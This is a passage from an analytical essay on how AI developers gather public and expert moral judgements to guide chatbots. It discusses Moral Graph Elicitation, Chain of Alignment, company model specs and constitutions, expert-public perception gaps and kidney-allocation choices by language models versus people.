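One participant first said that the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because life is sacred and she would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, the participant said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. The chatbot summarised her value as "Religious Adherence", which meant helping the user follow her religious beliefs. Participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" to be the wisest value in that part of the graph. Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience.

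Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because the process turned an ideological statement into a personal value that others could endorse. But the participant had made a moral judgement about abortion after thinking about her own life, and that judgement is no longer in the data. She could agree that the card describes something she cares about and still think that a chatbot following it would help someone do a terrible thing.

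The researchers could reply that they only needed to know how ChatGPT should talk to the girl, because it shouldn't take sides on abortion. They may be right that it shouldn't, but that is also a moral view about what chatbots should do, and they built it into the method instead of asking participants whether they agreed.

The method would lose something similar in the ventilator case. A nurse who thinks that switching off a ventilator is worse than never starting it might get a card about staying with patients and keeping promises. Those considerations are useful for a chatbot that talks to families, but an ethicist testing the equivalence thesis would also need to know her verdict.

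When they published the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet shown how a model trained on the results would behave. They also note that the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a person. A friend who had made the same decision might reasonably tell the daughter what she herself would do, but it is less clear that a chatbot should.

### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

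Konya and colleagues illustrate a different problem with an imagined member of the public, Alice, who is comparing a chatbot's possible replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive but has no medical training, so she may prefer a reply that makes survival less likely. If developers train the chatbot on her preference, they train it on her poor prediction as well as her good aim. People who share an aim may also appear to disagree because they predict different results.

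Their method, Chain of Alignment, therefore takes objectives from the public and rules for achieving them from experts. They tried it on three kinds of conversation about mental health: requests for information, non-urgent problems, and cases in which someone might be in danger. About 300 Americans discussed what the chatbot should achieve or avoid and which values should constrain it. GPT-4 condensed the most widely supported statements into objectives, and seven mental-health experts improved the wording. About 300 people then voted on the result. An objective needed more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group.

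The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation, with GPT-4's help. These are some of the pairs, in shortened form:

| Objective or value | Rule |
|---|---|
| The user feels validated and reassured, and becomes more hopeful | Try to highlight the user's strengths and positive actions |
| The user takes appropriate action to make the situation less urgent | Give enough detail for the user to act on a recommendation immediately |
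| The user avoids impulsive actions | Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to end a relationship |
| Compassion | Immediately acknowledge the user's distress |

Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score for an objective was the share who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt. If five of seven said it would help and one said it would hurt, it scored 4/7, or 0.57. A rule's weight was its average score across all the objectives. The weights averaged 0.35, and none was negative.

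GPT-4o scored how well each reply followed each rule, and the researchers took a weighted average of the scores to rate the reply. For 65 replies, these ratings correlated strongly with experts' ratings of how well the replies met the objectives (r = 0.84). This suggests that software can apply the rules to far more replies than experts could read. But the researchers judged success by the experts' opinions, so the result doesn't show that people in distress would be better off.

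The researchers asked experts whether they personally supported each rule, then what it would achieve. Personal support had a weak negative correlation with how useful the rule proved in predicting the experts' ratings of replies (−0.17 on average), while the answers about what it would achieve had a weak positive correlation (0.23). With so few experts and replies, the difference could be due to chance. But if it is real, developers should ask practitioners what a rule would do before asking whether they like it.

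#### Do ends and means come apart?

Separating objectives from rules makes sense when people agree about the aim and one group knows much more about how to achieve it. If everyone wants fewer suicides, psychiatrists are better placed than the public to say which replies would help.

The complete sets of objectives got between 96 and 98 per cent support, whereas a mental health policy from an earlier version of the process got 76 per cent. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily when they don't have to predict consequences. Another possible reason is that hardly anyone would vote against users feeling reassured. A hospital could probably get the same support for "treat dying patients with dignity", but that would not help it decide when to switch off a ventilator.

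The difficult moral questions arise when objectives conflict. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he has thought about killing himself, and begs it to just listen and not suggest that he call anyone. One reply might leave him feeling validated, and another might make him more likely to get help. The public approved both objectives, but that approval doesn't determine which matters more here.

The scoring formula averages over objectives, giving each equal weight, so it resolves such conflicts without anyone having considered them. Suppose there are fifteen objectives, and every expert thinks a rule would help with fourteen of them but make suicide more likely. The rule would score 13/15, or 0.87. The experts would presumably never write such a rule, but then users depend on the experts' judgement for protection, not on the method. The researchers could have used the public's ranking of the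 objectives to weight them.

Means can also be right or wrong in themselves. Lying to someone might well stop him from acting on impulse, but it could still be wrong. Konya and colleagues allow for this by asking the public for constraining values as well as outcomes, but people may not think of a constraint until they meet a case that needs it. In the ventilator case, the daughter thought of the promise because she had been there when the team made it. It might never have come up in a discussion of objectives for intensive care.

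The experts also influenced the ends directly by rewording the objectives before the public voted. And a word like "appropriate" in an objective leaves it to the experts to decide, when they write the rules, what a user ought to do.

The division can still be useful despite these problems. The researchers could ask the public to judge particular conversations in which the objectives conflict, after experts explain the probable consequences of each reply. That would fit Baderin's view that lay people are better at judging cases than at stating principles.

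### What companies do now

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says OpenAI had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people to prepare for wider public input. In August 2025, *Collective alignment* reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Their views largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

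OpenAI's HealthBench tests a model's answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. Anthropic writes and publishes its own constitution for its Claude models.

| Project | Whose judgement? | What do they supply? | Who or what combines it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Professional ethicists | Verdicts on cases | A machine-learning program |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Members of the public | Principles | Votes, with broad support across groups |
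| Moral Graph Elicitation | Members of the public | Values, and judgements about which are wiser | Majority judgements and PageRank |
| Chain of Alignment | Members of the public and mental-health experts | Objectives (public) and rules (experts) | Votes and a weighted average |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Company staff, with a public survey | A draft, and reactions to it | Company staff |
| HealthBench | Physicians | Criteria for good answers | A score |
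| Anthropic's constitution | Company staff | Principles | Company staff |

OpenAI's survey is a sensible way to look for blind spots. If people in many countries object to something in the Spec, OpenAI has a reason to reconsider it. But the public is commenting on a document that the company wrote, and the company decides which objections to accept. A survey of a thousand people also doesn't amount to public permission.

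HealthBench relies on practitioners for its criteria, and much of what it covers is medical. Physicians are the right people to say that an answer about chest pain should tell the user to call an ambulance. Other criteria could be moral. If a daughter asked about her father's ventilator, physicians might want the answer to explain the prognosis and say that withdrawing treatment is ethically the same as withholding it. Relatives who had been through it might care more about whether the answer pushed her towards a decision. Since developers want high scores, criteria that leave out such concerns could affect how models talk to patients and relatives.

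A company that writes its own principles can at least explain them and make them consistent, which is hard to do with statements from a thousand strangers. If the company publishes the principles, outsiders can also criticise them. But the people who write them may share assumptions that none of them notices, and few are likely to have nursed a dying patient.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a different concern in *Full-Stack Alignment*, that the plain text of documents like these doesn't settle how to apply them. Suppose a constitution tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could decide that the most helpful response is to give the answers, to refuse, or to explain the concepts. They argue that developers should record values in a more structured form that shows how each value relates to others and where it applies, as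 Moral Graph Elicitation does.

More structure would make it easier to see why a model preferred one value to another. But a values card is also a short piece of English text, and a language model has to work out what it implies for a particular conversation. Edelman and colleagues, who include the designers of Moral Graph Elicitation, acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

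### Do AI researchers and the public value the same things?

It would matter less who wrote the document if company staff and the public had the same values. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academics who work on AI with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI driving cars or running companies, including, among other things, whether each would be positive or negative if it happened.

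The academics' and the public's average ratings of the 71 topics had a correlation of 0.855, so the two groups mostly agreed about which developments would be better or worse than others. But the public's ratings were lower on average, at −19.7 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with −4.0 for the academics. Perceived benefits predicted the academics' ratings about three times as strongly as perceived risks did, and the public's about twice as strongly.

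| In ten years, AI … | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| independently drives automobiles | +50.0 | +3.6 |
| destroys many jobs | +2.9 | −33.5 |
| decides about our death | −58.0 | −51.4 |
| divides society | −78.1 | −40.1 |
| destroys humanity | −80.8 | −43.4 |

The academics were more positive overall but more negative about some of the worst outcomes. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative about AI dividing society or destroying humanity, but their figures show the opposite.) These figures are rough, since only about 25 academics rated each topic.

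The German public rated the destruction of humanity as only moderately bad, probably because many people answered quickly, avoided the ends of the scale or didn't take the question seriously. Brauner and colleagues say the survey captured emotional reactions more than careful thought. It is therefore weak evidence about either group's considered judgements.

The academics are also not practitioners in the sense that matters for the ventilator case. They know how AI systems work, which may help them predict what will happen, but they don't have a nurse's experience of frightened families or a driver's experience of losing his job. Their careers depend on AI, which might make them more favourable to it, though they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic. If people at AI companies are similar, documents they write on their own may allow more risk than the public would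 accept.

Public samples can also be less worried about AI than the public as a whole. Only 19 per cent of participants in the Chain of Alignment study were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent of Americans in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. People who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with technology. Developers who want to hear from sceptics will have to recruit them deliberately.

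### When people would rather toss a coin

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, using human answers from earlier studies. It didn't compare lay people with transplant doctors, so it can't show which group's judgement is better, but it does show what can be lost when a model replaces many people's judgements with its own.

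In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient about 17 per cent of the time. Most models did so less than 5 per cent of the time, and none more than about 6 per cent, even when the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times. People and models also sometimes preferred different patients. People usually gave age priority over drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. In cases designed to be controversial, models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain, and people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited.

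When participants could also choose to flip a coin, they often did so in nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Changing the wording of the third option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Dickerson and colleagues treat the coin flip as a sign of indecision, which may reflect an unresolved moral conflict or a need for more thought. But some people probably choose it because they have decided that the patients have equal claims, as a strict egalitarian might. Others may not want to be responsible for a death. Researchers could ask participants why they chose the coin, since a developer should respond differently to each reason. For example, a model could recommend a lottery if people think the patients have equal claims, but it should prompt for more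 information if people need it.

When developers decide what to ask people, they should consider that a survey that makes people choose between two patients, as the Moral Machine makes them choose between potential crash victims, will record a preference even from someone who thinks neither patient should have priority.

Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct four smaller models by training them on the actual choices of 132 people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58 per cent of new choices to 77 per cent, or from 45 to 66 per cent when flipping a coin was an option. But simple statistical models trained only on the same data did about as well.

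After this training, the models also chose the coin much more often, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. So developers can't assume that a model that sounds less certain has learned which questions people find difficult. If the daughter's chatbot made the same mistake, it might tell her that people disagree about whether doctors may lie to her, then confidently answer her question about the ventilator.
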